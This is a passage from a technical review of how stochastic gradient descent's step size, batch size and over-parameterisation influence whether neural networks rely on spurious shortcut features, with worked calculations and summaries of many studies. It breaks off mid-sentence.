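Their first proposition covers the third step. Suppose a network in a two-class task always follows the shortcut, and its predicted class outscores the other by kα on examples that agree with the shortcut and by kβ on examples that contradict it, where k is the overall scale of the outputs. The loss is log(1 + e^(−kα)), or about e^(−kα), on an agreeing example and log(1 + e^(kβ)), or about kβ, on a contradicting one. As k grows, the ratio of the total loss on contradicting examples to the total loss on agreeing ones grows like k·e^(αk), so the algorithm behaves as if the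 data contained many more contradicting examples than they do.

For a sense of scale, let 2.5 per cent of the examples contradict the shortcut and set α = β = 1:

| Output scale k | Share of the loss from contradicting examples | Their share of the pull on the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 6.5% |
| 3.7 | 79% | 50% |
| 5 | 95% | 79% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 99.8% |

In the row for k = 3.7, the majority and minority pull equally hard on the outputs. The outputs keep growing at smaller k, where the majority's pull is stronger, and shrink at larger k, where the minority's is. If the network could use only the shortcut, training with tiny steps would therefore settle at k = 3.7. Large steps can overshoot this point, after which the minority has the stronger pull.

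The proposition describes what happens once the outputs are large and does not involve the step size. Barsbey and colleagues rely on earlier research for the claim that large steps make the outputs larger. They argue that with small steps, the network instead memorises the contradicting examples one by one and keeps using the shortcut for the rest.

A second proposition covers the fourth step. It models the network as the sum of a core part, a shortcut part and a remainder, and states that the gradient on the shortcut part exceeds the gradient on the core part by a factor that grows exponentially with k. Much of this conclusion follows directly from the assumption that the core part has settled and the contradicting examples no longer change it.

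The experiments offer some independent support. In a ResNet-18 trained on Colored MNIST with a step size of 0.1, nearly all the filters that responded mainly to shape after about ten steps still did so at the end, while many that responded mainly to colour lost that preference. Across runs, unbiased accuracy also correlated closely with the peak share of the loss that came from contradicting examples during training. But a larger step size could raise both quantities independently, so the correlation does not establish that confident errors cause the improvement.

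Another explanation is based on the margin, the distance by which a classifier gets its examples right. *Don’t blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) shows in a linear model that gradient descent's tendency toward large margins leads it to depend more on the shortcut than on a feature that already determines the label. If large steps help by keeping training away from the solution with the largest margin, they should bring the losses on agreeing and contradicting examples closer together. Barsbey and colleagues found that the losses were further apart with large steps. The ratio of the average loss on agreeing examples to that on contradicting ones fell from 0.0039 with small steps to 0.0034 with large steps on Colored MNIST, and from 0.0095 to 0.0000074 on Double MNIST. The difference on Colored MNIST is slight, but neither result fits the margin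 explanation.

### Smaller batches

Mirzaie, Alipanah and colleagues (2026) report in *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning* (also titled *On the Role of Implicit Regularization of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Group Robustness*) that reliance on shortcuts falls as steps get larger and batches get smaller. Full-batch gradient descent lacks this benefit and may even increase the reliance. They prove this difference between the two methods for linear models, and they also find the effect of SGD in deep networks.

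Random sampling makes small batches differ in how well the shortcut works. If 5 per cent of the examples contradict it, about two thirds of batches of eight contain none of them, and in the others their share is at least 12.5 per cent. In batches of 256, the share usually lies between 3.6 and 6.4 per cent. Small batches therefore vary a little like training environments do, although they are drawn at random.

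PaperNotes' summary of *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning*, an unofficial one, describes the linear model. An example with label y = ±1 has two inputs, the core feature y and the shortcut Bz. The sign z equals y with probability 1 − ρ and is reversed otherwise, and B > 1 makes the shortcut the larger input. A linear classifier with weights w_y and w_z then has the exponential loss

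C(w) = (1 − ρ)e^(−w_y − Bw_z) + ρe^(−w_y + Bw_z).

Batches differ only in their share of contradicting examples. The penalty on batch gradients derived by Smith and colleagues therefore splits into the penalty that full-batch gradient descent also has and an extra term, (η/4)·Var·f(w), where Var is the variance of that share between batches. It is about ρ(1 − ρ)/b for batches of b examples, so the strength of the term depends on η/b. Differentiating the loss gives

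f(w) = e^(−2w_y) · [(B² + 1)(e^(2Bw_z) + e^(−2Bw_z)) + 2(B² − 1)].

For any fixed w_y, this is smallest at w_z = 0, and it shrinks as w_y grows, so the term favours the core feature.

The same model suggests why full-batch gradient descent moves the other way. If the total size of the weights is limited, as it must be to stop them growing forever, any increase in w_z comes at the expense of w_y. The best compromise therefore keeps w_z below the value at which the pulls of the agreeing and contradicting examples balance, so the gradient still points toward a larger w_z. A penalty on the full gradient favours larger values of w_z because this pull is weaker there.

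According to PaperNotes, the theorems hold for ρ below one third, a large B and enough data. Full-batch gradient descent raises w_z by at least a constant times η√(ρ(1 − ρ)). With SGD, the change in w_z is at most

η√(ρ(1 − ρ)) · (C₁ − C₂B/b),

apart from smaller terms, where C₁ and C₂ are constants. It is negative when b is small enough compared with B. PaperNotes comments that stronger shortcuts require smaller batches, but this formula implies that a larger B allows larger ones. The theorem also promises only a shift toward the core feature: the shortcut may keep a substantial weight.

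For deep networks, the summary lists worst-group accuracies from experiments with 5 per cent contradicting examples. Each figure is the best result among six step sizes.

| Dataset | Batch of 8 | Batch of 16 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 67.5 | 68.4 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| Domino (paired images) | 59.3 | 56.3 | 51.9 | 43.4 |
| Waterbirds | 79.7 | 77.7 | 67.9 | 68.2 |
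| CelebA | 46.0 | 51.9 | 40.5 | 45.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.1 | 78.9 | 78.8 | 77.9 |

The best batch size was 8 or 16 on every dataset. The advantage was large for Domino and Waterbirds, small for Colored MNIST and CIFAR-10, and irregular for CelebA, where batches of 256 did nearly as well as batches of 8. With a fixed step size, a language model's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments, a collection of online comments, was 60.7 per cent with batches of 8 and 53.7 per cent with batches of 128. Its average accuracy stayed near 92 per cent, so the smaller batches did not improve accuracy overall.

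The best results differ from row to row in the table, so the ratio η/b is not all that matters. If it were, larger steps could make up for larger batches. Training may become unstable before the steps are large enough to do so. PaperNotes reports that worst-group accuracy rises with the step size up to a point, then falls as training becomes unstable. The number of updates may also matter, since smaller batches mean more updates per pass through the data. Choosing the step size by worst-group accuracy requires knowing which examples contradict the shortcut, and anyone who knows that can use more direct remedies.

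*The Silent Helper* (2025) also finds that larger steps and smaller batches improve worst-group accuracy by more than general gains in accuracy would explain. *On the Potential of the Four-Point Model* (2025) analyses the linear model and links small batches to faster learning of the invariant feature. *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect* (Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio, 2024) proves that small-batch SGD shrinks the first-layer weights on irrelevant inputs, again with a strength proportional to η/b. Full-batch gradient descent needed an explicit penalty to do the same. This result concerns inputs unrelated to the outcome, which should be easier to discard than a shortcut that is right 95 per cent of the time.

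The benefit of small batches may depend on repeated passes through the data. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2024) compared such training with online learning, in which every example is new. In experiments that included image networks and a small language model, small batches improved results with repeated data but not in online learning. The study measured general performance, so the effect on reliance on spurious features could be different. The finding is still a reason for caution about expecting small batches to help models that see most of their data only once.

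### Benign oscillation

Two studies from 2023 had already linked large steps to the features a network learns, and both emphasise the oscillation that such steps cause. In *Benign Oscillation of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2023) consider images made of three patches. One patch always contains a weak signal that indicates the label, such as an object's shape. In most images, a second patch contains a strong signal, such as a background, that also agrees with the label. In the rest, this patch contains noise instead, so the strong signal never contradicts the label. The third patch is always noise.

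With small steps, a two-layer convolutional network fits most of the images through the strong signal. The errors on those images then vanish, and the network fits the rest largely through their noise. Lu and colleagues prove that the weak signal stays at about its initial level. With large steps, the output keeps jumping above and below its target, so the errors never vanish, and the weak signal grows.

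The reason is the same asymmetry of multiplication that makes a varying signal shrink in the running example. Consider a single image without noise, and let s² be the output produced by the strong signal, with a target of 1. Each step changes s to

s(1 + κ(1 − s²)),

where κ is proportional to the step size and to the squared size of the strong signal. For κ = 7/6, the output can alternate between 4/7 and 9/7, and s is multiplied by 3/2 and 2/3 in turn. The strong signal ends each cycle where it began, but the output falls short of its target by 3/7 and exceeds it by only 2/7. On average, then, the error calls for more signal.

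The weak signal responds to the same errors more slowly. In the simulation by Lu and colleagues, its squared size is 4 per cent of the strong signal's, so its factors are 1.02 and 0.987. Multiplied together, they give a gain of about 0.6 per cent over each pair of steps, which accumulates until the network uses the weak signal substantially.

The theorem doesn't prove that this oscillation occurs. It assumes that the output stays at least 0.2 away from its target on images with the strong signal. The allowed step sizes seem too small for that, since they correspond to values of κ between 0.5 and 0.8, and in the one-image recursion the output settles at its target whenever κ is below 1. Lu and colleagues used η = 1.2 in their simulation, which is above the theorem's range because κ equals η in the simulation's units. The simulation had 16 training images, two of them without the strong signal.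 Test accuracy was 99.4 per cent with η = 1.2 and 93.75 per cent with η = 0.1. One in eight test images lacked the strong signal, so a network that guessed on those and classified the rest correctly would also score 93.75 per cent.

With large steps, the network in this model learns the invariant feature but also keeps the strong one. It therefore classifies images without the background cue more accurately, but it could still misclassify images whose background is associated with the wrong label.

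### Opposing signals

Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent and looked for the images whose loss changed most from one step to the next. These images formed pairs of groups that shared a prominent feature but had different labels, such as planes against a blue sky and other objects against a blue sky. When the loss on one group rose, the loss on the other fell.

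The proposed explanation uses a hypothetical direction in parameter space, called "sky = plane". Early in training, the network learns that sky makes a plane more likely, and the gradients from the two groups balance. As the network amplifies useful features, its outputs become more sensitive to small changes along this direction, so the loss curves more sharply. Once the curvature exceeds about 2/η, where η is the step size, each step overshoots the balance, and the high loss alternates between the two groups. The group that the feature currently harms has the larger gradient, so the network gradually gives the feature less weight.

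A comparison of step sizes supports this account. In another image network, the response to features such as sky at first developed the same way with ordinary and very small steps. After oscillation began, the response slowly declined with ordinary steps but kept growing with very small ones. The experiment used full batches, so random differences between batches cannot explain the decline.

The mathematical model of Rosenfeld and Risteski covers less. A two-layer linear network predicts

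c·(bᵀx + b₀ᵀx₀),

where x contains ordinary features and x₀ is zero except in a few outliers, where it is large and equally likely to be positive or negative. The outcome depends on the size of x₀ and not on its sign, so a linear network does best to ignore x₀. Rosenfeld and Risteski prove that b₀ first shrinks quickly and that the curvature along it later grows. When the step size exceeds 16/(5‖β‖α), where β is the vector of true coefficients on x and α measures the size of the outlier feature, b₀ starts to oscillate with increasing magnitude. In the model, then, oscillation at first brings the unwanted feature back. The later decline appears only in experiments and simulations, and Rosenfeld and Risteski offer its benefit for generalisation as a possibility.

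### How do these mechanisms differ from switching environments?

All of these effects require steps of finite size, and all except benign oscillation act against features that help on some examples and hurt on others. In benign oscillation, the strong signal never hurts. Mirzaie and colleagues' mechanism is closest to the one in the running example because both work through differences between batch gradients. In shuffled training, however, those differences come from chance and are usually much smaller.

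A minority of 5 per cent provides too little variation to suppress the spurious feature as in the running example. Suppose the spurious strength ξ is 1 in 95 per cent of examples and −1 in the rest, and each step uses one example, which makes the variation as large as possible. The average of log(1 + ηξ) is still positive for practically every step size below 1, so q keeps growing. At step sizes above 1, the invariant part no longer settles at its correct value. Mirzaie and colleagues can prove a benefit with so little variation because they show only that the weight on the spurious feature is smaller, not that it disappears.

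The effects also differ in how long they last. In the running example, the spurious signal returns if the step size later falls below the threshold for suppression. With a shortcut, the errors disappear once the network has learned the core feature, and little remains to bring the shortcut back. Consistent with this, Barsbey and colleagues reduced the step size after 1,000 steps and kept nearly all of the benefit.

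The studies disagree most about full-batch training, where every step uses all the data. Confident errors and opposing signals should still weaken a shortcut in this setting, and Rosenfeld and Risteski observed this. Mirzaie and colleagues, however, find no benefit from full-batch gradient descent. The results may be compatible, because Mirzaie and colleagues' theory treats the effect of step size as a small correction, while the shortcut in Rosenfeld and Risteski's experiments began to weaken only after the steps had become large enough to overshoot.

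An experiment could separate the two kinds of explanation by controlling the make-up of the batches. It would train networks with large steps and batches of 20 on a dataset in which 5 per cent of the examples contradict the shortcut. In one condition, the batches are random, and about 36 per cent of them contain no contradicting example. In the other, every batch contains exactly one. Both conditions have the same step size, batch size, number of updates and overall share of contradicting examples. The balanced batches should lose most of the benefit if differences between batches drive the effect, but keep it if confident errors or overshooting do.

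## Does over-parameterisation help or hurt?

An image network often has more parameters than training examples, builds its predictions from products of parameters, and ends training with almost no error on the training data. These three properties affect spurious features differently, but discussions of over-parameterisation tend to treat them as one. The matrix model of Xu and colleagues has spare parameters and a product form, but its final predictor does not fit the data. In the running example, suppressing the spurious signal requires the product form but not spare parameters. Fitting the training data exactly can make invariance impossible.

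### A plain weight in place of a product

Xu and colleagues conjecture that their result may not need over-parameterisation, and leave the question to future work. The running example allows a direct check that they do not carry out. Replace q², the weight on the spurious signal, with a single parameter w. A step in an environment of strength ξ is then

w ← w − η(w − ξ) = (1 − η)w + ηξ.

The mean of w follows the same rule with ξ replaced by its average, 1. It therefore converges to the pooled value, 1, at every step size η between 0 and 2. The modified loss of Smith and colleagues predicts this limit for small steps. Random switching keeps w fluctuating around 1 with a long-run variance of 25η/(2 − η), which increases with η. At η = 0.1, where q typically shrinks to zero, w has a standard deviation of about 1.15. If the environments strictly alternate at this step size, w ends up cycling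 between 0.74 and 1.26.

Unlike the noise in q, the noise in w does not fade near zero. *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (2021) describes the general case of constant noise, in which the mean of the parameters converges and their variance settles at a positive value.

Adding parameters makes no real difference if they aren't multiplied together. If a weight w is written as a sum w₁ + … + w_k, every term receives the same gradient, so training each term with step size η makes the sum behave like a single weight with step size kη.

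The reverse case, a product without spare parameters, is more interesting. Suppose that U has one column instead of d, so that the model has room for only one direction. Write the column as pu + qv. Both parts now compete for the same length, and a step multiplies

p by 1 + η(1 − p² − q²), and q by 1 + η(ξ − p² − q²).

Once p is near 1 and q is small, the factors for q are 1 − 5η and 1 + 5η. Their product is 1 − 25η², which is below 1 however small the step. At η = 0.05, the spurious signal eventually returns in the full matrix but disappears permanently in the single column. It also disappears in the single column at η = 0.01, but q takes about 3,700 steps to fall to 1 per cent of p.

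| Fitted form | Spare parameters | Product | Step sizes that suppress the spurious signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight w | no | no | none |
| Sum of k weights | yes | no | none |
| One column, pu + qv | no | yes | all below 0.28 |
| Full matrix U | yes | yes | 1/12 to 1/3 |

The calculation supports the part of the conjecture about the number of parameters. In this example, spare parameters are even a handicap, because they can fit the spurious signal separately from the invariant one. But the single-column case is favourable because the number of columns matches the rank of the invariant signal, which is unknown in practice, and because the two signals have the same average strength. If the spurious strengths were −3 and 7, with an average of 2, the factors for q would be 1 − 4η and 1 + 6η, and the threshold would again be 1/12.

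Networks contain products because each hidden unit's output is multiplied by its outgoing weight. Chen and colleagues show that this creates traps, states that stochastic gradient descent cannot leave, for any activation function that is zero at zero. If a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights are all zero, no batch produces a gradient that changes them. Two units in the same layer with identical weights also stay identical. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units has 100 traps of the first kind and 4,950 of the second, and a wider network has more. Such a trap removes a spurious feature without affecting core features only if the spurious feature has its own units, as in the quadratic network of Xu and colleagues. If a unit responds to a mixture of core and spurious features, its collapse would remove both.

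### When an exact fit rules out invariance

Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove that fitting the training data can defeat every method of learning an invariant classifier, including methods that know which environment each example came from. In their model the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

x = y·μc + θy·μs + Gaussian noise of variance σ² in each coordinate.

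The core direction μc and the spurious direction μs are perpendicular. Each environment has a number θ, between −1 and 1, that sets how the spurious direction relates to the label. The training data come from two environments, one with θ₁ = 1 and the other with a different value θ₂. The dimension d exceeds the total number of examples N = N₁ + N₂. Wald and colleagues evaluate a linear classifier w by its robust error, its error at the worst θ between −1 and 1.

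They call a classifier interpolating if it gets every training example right by a margin: y⟨w, x⟩/‖w‖ must exceed γ√(σ²d) for some γ > 0, which may be very small. For sample sizes above 65, any γ up to 1/(4√N) and any θ₂ above −N₁γ/√(288N₂), they show that some choice of signal strengths, noise and dimension makes three statements true, each with probability at least 99 per cent:

- A two-stage method that does not interpolate achieves a robust error as small as desired.
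- Interpolation is easy, since simply averaging the vectors yᵢxᵢ gives a classifier that separates the data.
- If μc and μs point in random directions, every classifier that a method learns from the data and that separates them with margin γ has a robust error of at least one half.

An error of one half is no better than guessing. The classifier μc is invariant and also separates the training data. The difficulty is finding it, because no procedure can reliably tell it apart from the many other separating classifiers.

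The proof turns on how a classifier in high dimension manages to fit its examples. Any part of w outside the span of the training inputs is almost perpendicular to both signals, so it has practically no effect on new predictions. That leaves classifiers of the form w = Σβᵢyᵢxᵢ. The noise makes different inputs nearly perpendicular, so the margin on example i comes mostly from its own coefficient βᵢ, and fitting every example forces all the coefficients to be positive. Apart from noise, the alignments with the two signals are

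core: ‖μc‖²(B₁ + B₂), and spurious: ‖μs‖²(B₁ + θ₂B₂),

where B₁ and B₂ are the sums of the coefficients in the two environments. If θ₂ = 0, only B₁ = 0 would remove the spurious part, and the margin forbids that. When the spurious alignment is at least as large as the core alignment, reversing the spurious relation (θ = −1) cancels or overturns the prediction.

By the same formula, when θ₂ = −2/3 (the ratio of the strengths −4 and 6 in the running example), a classifier can set B₂ = 1.5B₁ and cancel the spurious part with every coefficient still positive. The theorem's condition on θ₂ excludes this case unless the first environment has more than 2,000 times as many examples as the second. For equal sample sizes and the largest allowed margin, the condition requires θ₂ to be above about −0.01, so the spurious relation can vanish in the second environment but can reverse only very slightly.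 The constants may be loose, but the theorem mainly covers spurious relations that weaken, whereas the matrix sensing theorem requires them to vary widely across environments.

Wald and colleagues' successful method is also over-parameterised. It trains a separate classifier for each of the two environments on half of the data, then combines them with weights v₁ and v₂ fitted on the other half. The weights must give positive examples the same average score in both environments. With enough data, this forces v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂ = 0, which cancels the spurious part. The second stage fits only these two weights, so it cannot fit individual examples.

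In simulations with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other, Wald and colleagues compared this method with ordinary training and with five methods that encourage invariance or protect the worst group, including invariant risk minimisation. In low dimensions, these five clearly improved on ordinary training. As the dimension grew, all five began to fit the data perfectly and lost their advantage, and invariant risk minimisation became practically identical to ordinary training. On the Waterbirds images, a penalty for unequal error rates stopped working once the model had about 1,000 random features and could interpolate. In the two-stage method, the penalty reduced the gap in error rates by 20 per cent on average, whatever the number of features. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) proves that fitting the data closely also reduces robustness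 to small, deliberate changes to the input.

### Spare parameters as hidden regularisation

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, ask how much of a spurious correlation ordinary regression learns. An input consists of a core part x and a spurious part s, each with d coordinates. The label g depends linearly on x plus noise, and s is correlated with x but adds nothing once x is known. Their measure combines the spurious part of one example with an unrelated core part x̃:

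C = Cov(f(x̃, s), g).

One such input would be a picture of a truck pasted onto the background of a boat photograph. If the prediction still leans toward "boat", the model has used the background, and C is positive.

Without regularisation, and with more examples than the 2d parameters, the expected value of C is zero, because least squares recovers the true coefficients up to noise and those on s are zero. This depends on s being useless given x. The hospital bill is still useful given severity, and least squares puts most of the weight on the bill. Ridge regression, which adds λ times the sum of squared coefficients to the loss, changes the expected value of C. For large n and d, Bombari and Mondelli give an exact formula for C in terms of the covariance of the inputs and an effective penalty τ that grows with λ.

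The formula is simplest with one core and one spurious variable, each of variance 1, with correlation 0.9 and a true core coefficient of 1:

| Effective penalty τ | Core coefficient | Spurious coefficient | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

A squared penalty is smaller for two medium coefficients than for one large one, so the regression splits the weight between correlated variables. Only a very strong penalty brings C down again, by shrinking the whole prediction.

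With noisy labels, some regularisation also lowers the test loss on data from the training distribution. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, with enough data and uncorrelated core coordinates of equal variance, the regularisation strength λ that minimises this loss lies in a range where C is positive and increases with λ. Tuning λ on held-out data from the training distribution therefore produces a model that relies somewhat on the spurious part.

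Over-parameterisation enters through random features. The model φ(Vz)ᵀθ passes the input z = (x, s) through a fixed random matrix V and an activation function φ, and trains only the p output weights θ. When p is much larger than n, Bombari and Mondelli prove that its predictions approach those of linear ridge regression on the original input, with penalty

λ̃ = (2d/n)·(μ̃²/μ₁²) + (2d/p)·(λ/μ₁²),

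where μ₁² measures the linear part of the activation function and μ̃² the rest. The first term remains when λ = 0. An over-parameterised model that fits its data exactly thus predicts like a regularised linear model that does not, and it picks up spurious correlations in the same way. The nonlinear part of the features gives each training example a component of its own, which absorbs what the linear part leaves unexplained. In their experiment with d = 400 and n = 2,000, the common activation function tanh gave a clearly positive C without any explicit penalty, whereas a nearly linear activation function gave almost none.

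The first term does not contain p, so adding parameters has little effect once p far exceeds n. We also cannot use this model to test the effect of a product, because V is fixed and the predictions are linear in the trained weights.

In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) study a related model with two groups of examples. They divide the gap between the groups' test errors under one shared model by the gap when each group has its own model. They represent short training by a strong ridge penalty, and with three features for every four examples, the ratio then stayed near 1. Longer training generally pushed it above 1 when parameters outnumbered examples and below 1 when they did not. In another setting, where one group had extra features, a gap between the groups remained no matter how large the model was.

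### Larger models and the worst group

The idea that increasing a model's size itself makes it rely more on shortcuts comes largely from Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. They gave each group of examples the same total weight in the loss, a standard remedy for shortcuts, and varied the size of the model. On the CelebA portraits, the narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6 per cent, while networks wide enough to fit all the training data had errors above 60 per cent. On Waterbirds, the worst-group error was 26.6 per cent with 90 random features and at least 42.4 per cent for models that fitted all the training data. Average error fell as model size increased on both datasets.

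Sagawa and colleagues argue that large models tend to learn solutions that require memorising few examples. In their synthetic data, 90 per cent of the 3,000 examples agree with the shortcut, and the core features are noisy. The best rule based on the core features misclassifies about 16 per cent of examples, which leaves about 480 to memorise. A rule based on the shortcut leaves only the 300 that contradict it. A small model cannot memorise 300 heavily weighted exceptions, so it has to use the core features. When they made the groups equal in size, a shortcut rule would have left half of the examples to memorise, and larger models did better on the worst group.

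This finding is narrower than its reputation because it concerns a reweighted loss. Without the reweighting, Sagawa and colleagues found poor worst-group error at every model size. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) reports that under ordinary training larger models never did worse on the worst group, and that larger pretrained models did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained models of 3.4 to 101 million parameters. Larger models generally did better on the worst group when the number of examples per label was balanced suitably for the dataset. Otherwise, size made no difference or did harm. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the improvement continued well beyond the size at which the models fitted all the training data, so an exact fit is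 not always harmful in practice.

More recent evidence is mixed. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained small transformers to tell whether the sum of five integers is odd, with the parity of the largest integer as a shortcut. When the shortcut was right in 90 per cent of examples, 23 of 30 two-layer models with two attention heads at some point correctly classified every example in a test set that contradicted the shortcut, compared with none of the 30 one-layer models with a single head. Gradients from the contradicting examples grew to roughly 9 to 17 times the size of the others, much as in Barsbey and colleagues' account of confident errors, but only the deeper models seemed able to learn a new rule from them. On one of the four tasks, however, the shallower models did better. With a stronger penalty on the weights, 15 of 21 successful models later returned to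 nearly following the shortcut.

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compares 194 public models that match images with text, without training them further. CelebA tests one shortcut, gender as a cue to hair colour. UrbanCars tests two at once, the background and a nearby object as cues to the type of car.

| | ImageNet, overall accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
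|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Rank correlation with size of training set | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Mean change with a larger model, all else equal | +2.6 | −0.6 | −4.2 |

The last row is the most informative because it compares models of the same family with the same training data, image resolution and patch size. On UrbanCars the larger model did better in 12 of the 26 comparisons and worse in 13, so the average is negative more because some of the losses were large than because larger models regularly did worse. Models trained on one curated dataset averaged 78.7 per cent on UrbanCars, against 54.1 for models trained on a similar amount of unfiltered data. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole difference to curation, but the two averages also cover different models. Some of the training sets contain billions of image-text pairs,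 more than most of the models have parameters, so the larger models here are not necessarily over-parameterised.

### Compatibility with the matrix sensing theorem

None of these results contradicts the theorem of Xu and colleagues. Wald and colleagues rule out invariance for classifiers that fit all their training data, but the matrix model is still far from fitting its data when training ends, with squared errors of 16 and 36 in the running example.

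Some matrix may well fit the training data better than the invariant signal does. A symmetric d × d matrix has about d²/2 free entries, and in very high dimension a whole run can use far fewer examples than that. Some matrix then reproduces every outcome from both environments. The run in the theorem, which lasts only on the order of log(1/α)/η steps and draws new examples at each one, ends near the invariant signal instead. The two-stage method of Wald and colleagues is similar in that it also could fit all the training data but doesn't.

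Repeated passes through a fixed dataset could give a different result, because an exact fit would remove the disagreement between environments, as in the colour task of Shi and colleagues. It is an open question whether SGD in the product form would reach an exact fit, because the theorem does not cover repeated data or long training.

Stopping before an exact fit does not by itself prevent a model from relying on the spurious direction. In the low-dimensional simulations of Wald and colleagues, models trained the ordinary way did not interpolate, yet they still relied on that direction more than models trained with the invariance methods did. In the running example, the plain weight w never fits either environment and hovers around the associational value however long training lasts.

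## When does SGD learn the spurious feature instead?

In most classification tasks, unlike in the running example, prediction errors can disappear. The first feature to eliminate them may leave no training signal for learning any other.

### Simplicity bias

Neural networks trained by gradient descent tend to rely on simple features even when harder ones are just as informative. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. A model with two parameters shows how it can arise. Let the prediction be 2p² + q² and the target 1, where p belongs to an easy feature and q to a harder one. If e is the current error, 1 − 2p² − q², a gradient step on half the squared error multiplies

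p by 1 + 4ηe, and q by 1 + 2ηe.

With small steps, log p grows twice as fast as log q. If both p and q start at 0.001, p grows about 700-fold by the time the error vanishes, but q grows only 27-fold. The harder feature then supplies less than 0.1 per cent of the output, and q stops growing because no error remains.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an extreme case that Shah and colleagues (2020) found. Each of their images joined a handwritten 0 to a car or a handwritten 1 to a truck, so either half was enough to determine the class. The trained networks ignored the vehicles completely, and replacing the vehicles did not change the predictions. Larger networks, regularisation and ensembles did not change this. By keeping only the strongest components, the later work found networks that do use the vehicles, so the preference for digits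 is not a limit on what such networks can represent.

A shortcut can also come first when it is sometimes wrong. Let ρ be the share of training examples that contradict it. Agreeing examples strengthen the shortcut and contradicting ones weaken it, so its early growth is proportional to the difference between their shares, 1 − 2ρ. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove that the shortcut dominates early training if

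βₛ(1 − 2ρ) > β_c,

where βₛ and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature. For a time, the expected margin is then positive on agreeing examples and negative on contradicting ones. In Waterbirds, where ρ is about 5 per cent, the background needs to be only 1.11 times as strong as the bird. When Fazla and Hashemi fed a ResNet-50 the backgrounds and the birds separately during training, its response to the backgrounds did settle much sooner. Their proof covers very wide networks whose internal features barely change, and it leaves the strengths as unknown quantities, so the condition explains the order of learning better than it predicts it.

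Whether the network later switches to the core feature depends partly on the amount of data. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, compare learning to compressing the labels. A compressor should choose a more complex rule only if the bits it saves on encoding the data exceed the extra bits needed to describe the rule. Suppose the core rule takes 500 more bits to describe than a shortcut that is wrong 5 per cent of the time. Encoding the shortcut's mistakes takes about 0.29 bits per example, so the core rule gives the shorter total encoding beyond roughly 1,750 examples. More data can also do harm, since it may favour a complex but unreliable cue. Kasetty and colleagues found that neural networks changed features in the same order as an optimal compressor.

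### A proof for the XOR problem

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that a shortcut can keep SGD from learning a rule that it would otherwise learn. Each input has d coordinates equal to +1 or −1, and the label is

y = −x₁x₂.

This is the exclusive-or (XOR) rule, in which the label is +1 when the first two coordinates differ and −1 when they match. Neither coordinate alone helps predict the label. The third coordinate is the shortcut, which equals the label with probability 1 − ρ and its opposite with probability ρ. The remaining coordinates are random.

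The network has N hidden units with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values by zero:

f(x) = (1/N) Σⱼ aⱼ max(0, wⱼᵀx).

SGD trains both layers at once on the logistic loss and draws new examples at every step. At the start, the average pull on a unit's shortcut weight is close to a(½ − ρ), however small that weight is. The pull on its XOR weights is mostly proportional to their present size, with an additional push that is smaller than the shortcut's by a factor of roughly √d. Both parts can grow exponentially, but the shortcut has a large head start. Training then goes through three phases, where θ is the initial size of the weights:

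| Phase | Number of steps, up to constants | Development |
|---|---|---|
| Ia | √(log d / d) / η | Each unit's shortcut weight takes the sign of its output weight |
| Ib | log log d / η | The shortcut grows exponentially until it determines nearly every prediction |
| II | (log d / log log d + log(1/θ)) / η | The shortcut grows more slowly, and the XOR part stays very small |

In phase II, the growth rate of the shortcut weight is proportional to

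1 − ρ − 1/(1 + e^(−γ)),

where γ is the average margin on agreeing examples. Growth stops at γ = log((1 − ρ)/ρ), where the agreeing and contradicting examples pull equally hard. For ρ = 2.5 per cent, this margin is 3.7, the same balance point as in the earlier calculation about confident errors. On the way there, the errors on agreeing examples shrink like e^(−γ), and with them most of the gradient that would have taught the network XOR.

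The theorem covers the strongest correlations, for which ρ falls to zero faster than 1/log d as the dimension d grows. After on the order of log d/η steps, or slightly fewer, the network classifies almost all agreeing examples correctly and almost all contradicting ones wrongly. Without the shortcut, SGD could learn XOR from about as many examples. However, the theorem describes the network at a set time and does not establish that it would still classify examples this way after further training.

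For a fixed ρ, LaBonte and Muthukumar have simulations and an idealised calculation for one unit. Once the shortcut reaches its balance point, the two groups of examples still have errors. Their pulls cancel on the shortcut but add up on the XOR rule, which both groups obey. The XOR weight therefore grows at the rate 2ρ(1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ)/ρ) per unit of η times the number of steps. With η = 0.05 and an XOR weight that starts at 0.001, their formula gives these times:

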